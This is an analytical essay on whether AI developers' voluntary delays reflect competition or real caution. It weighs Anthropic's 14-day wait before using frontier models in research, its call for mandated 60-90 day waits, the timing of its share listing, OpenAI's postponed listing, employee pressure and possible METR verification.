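Anthropic's waiting periods come closest to measuring how rivals affect a company's choice. The company now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. It wants Congress to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long. A company under pressure from rivals would behave this way, accepting a short delay on its own and a longer one if its rivals had to wait too. But the 14-day wait is an experiment, and Anthropic can ask for a longer one without having to observe it unless Congress agrees.

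Rivalry cannot fully explain why these companies keep building. Amodei rejects a complete pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not get AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. Only the first reason depends on a rival. The other two would also apply to a developer with no competitors, like the planners in Jones's and Bostrom's models. Altman and Brockman also write that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". These leaders seem to want to slow the race but keep building, even if everyone else stopped.

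thezvi asks Amodei to say directly whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. His answer would separate his fear of losing from his belief that the gamble is worthwhile. His January remark about a joint pause did not specify how long it would last.

Companies may support common rules for different reasons, which makes their support hard to interpret. A leading company might want to preserve its position, and one that has fallen behind might want time to catch up. A company that fears a catastrophe might want itself and its rivals to slow down. The proposed rules could help distinguish these motives if they were specific enough to show who would lose most. A company about to take the lead would give up more by supporting a limit than one struggling to keep pace.

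Tech Trenches suspects that Anthropic's delay was partly publicity. The company listed its shares on 19 November and, eleven days later, published the essay announcing the delay. Its prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and the risk that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. The shares rose about 7 percent on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise doesn't show what investors thought of the delay. The prospectus is better evidence, because a false statement there could bring legal penalties. Tech Trenches also accepts that Anthropic probably postponed something.

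OpenAI's conduct before its own planned listing suggests the opposite. Huamani and Chan report that it decided not to go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Postponing a sale of shares could be costly, so the decision is more informative than an essay. But a company recovering from a serious security incident might also have expected a low price for its shares.

A company's motives also include those of its employees. According to the Axios article, many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and some want to stop training new ones. Even a chief executive who cared only about winning might slow down to keep them. Amodei describes a similar effect in recruitment. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says that those companies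 then take more interest in it. Companies competing for researchers can therefore benefit from caution, even when speed helps them win customers. thezvi likes Amodei's approach but notes that applicants may praise a company's safety work because they want the job.

The strongest evidence of caution would be a long, publicly visible delay that followed no incident and made the company lose its lead. Anthropic's November delay comes closest, although outsiders have seen neither the original start date nor proof that training has stopped. METR's staff could check both from inside the company. A published report with the planned and actual dates would show whether the delay happened and how long it lasted, but not whether Anthropic would have waited longer without rivals.
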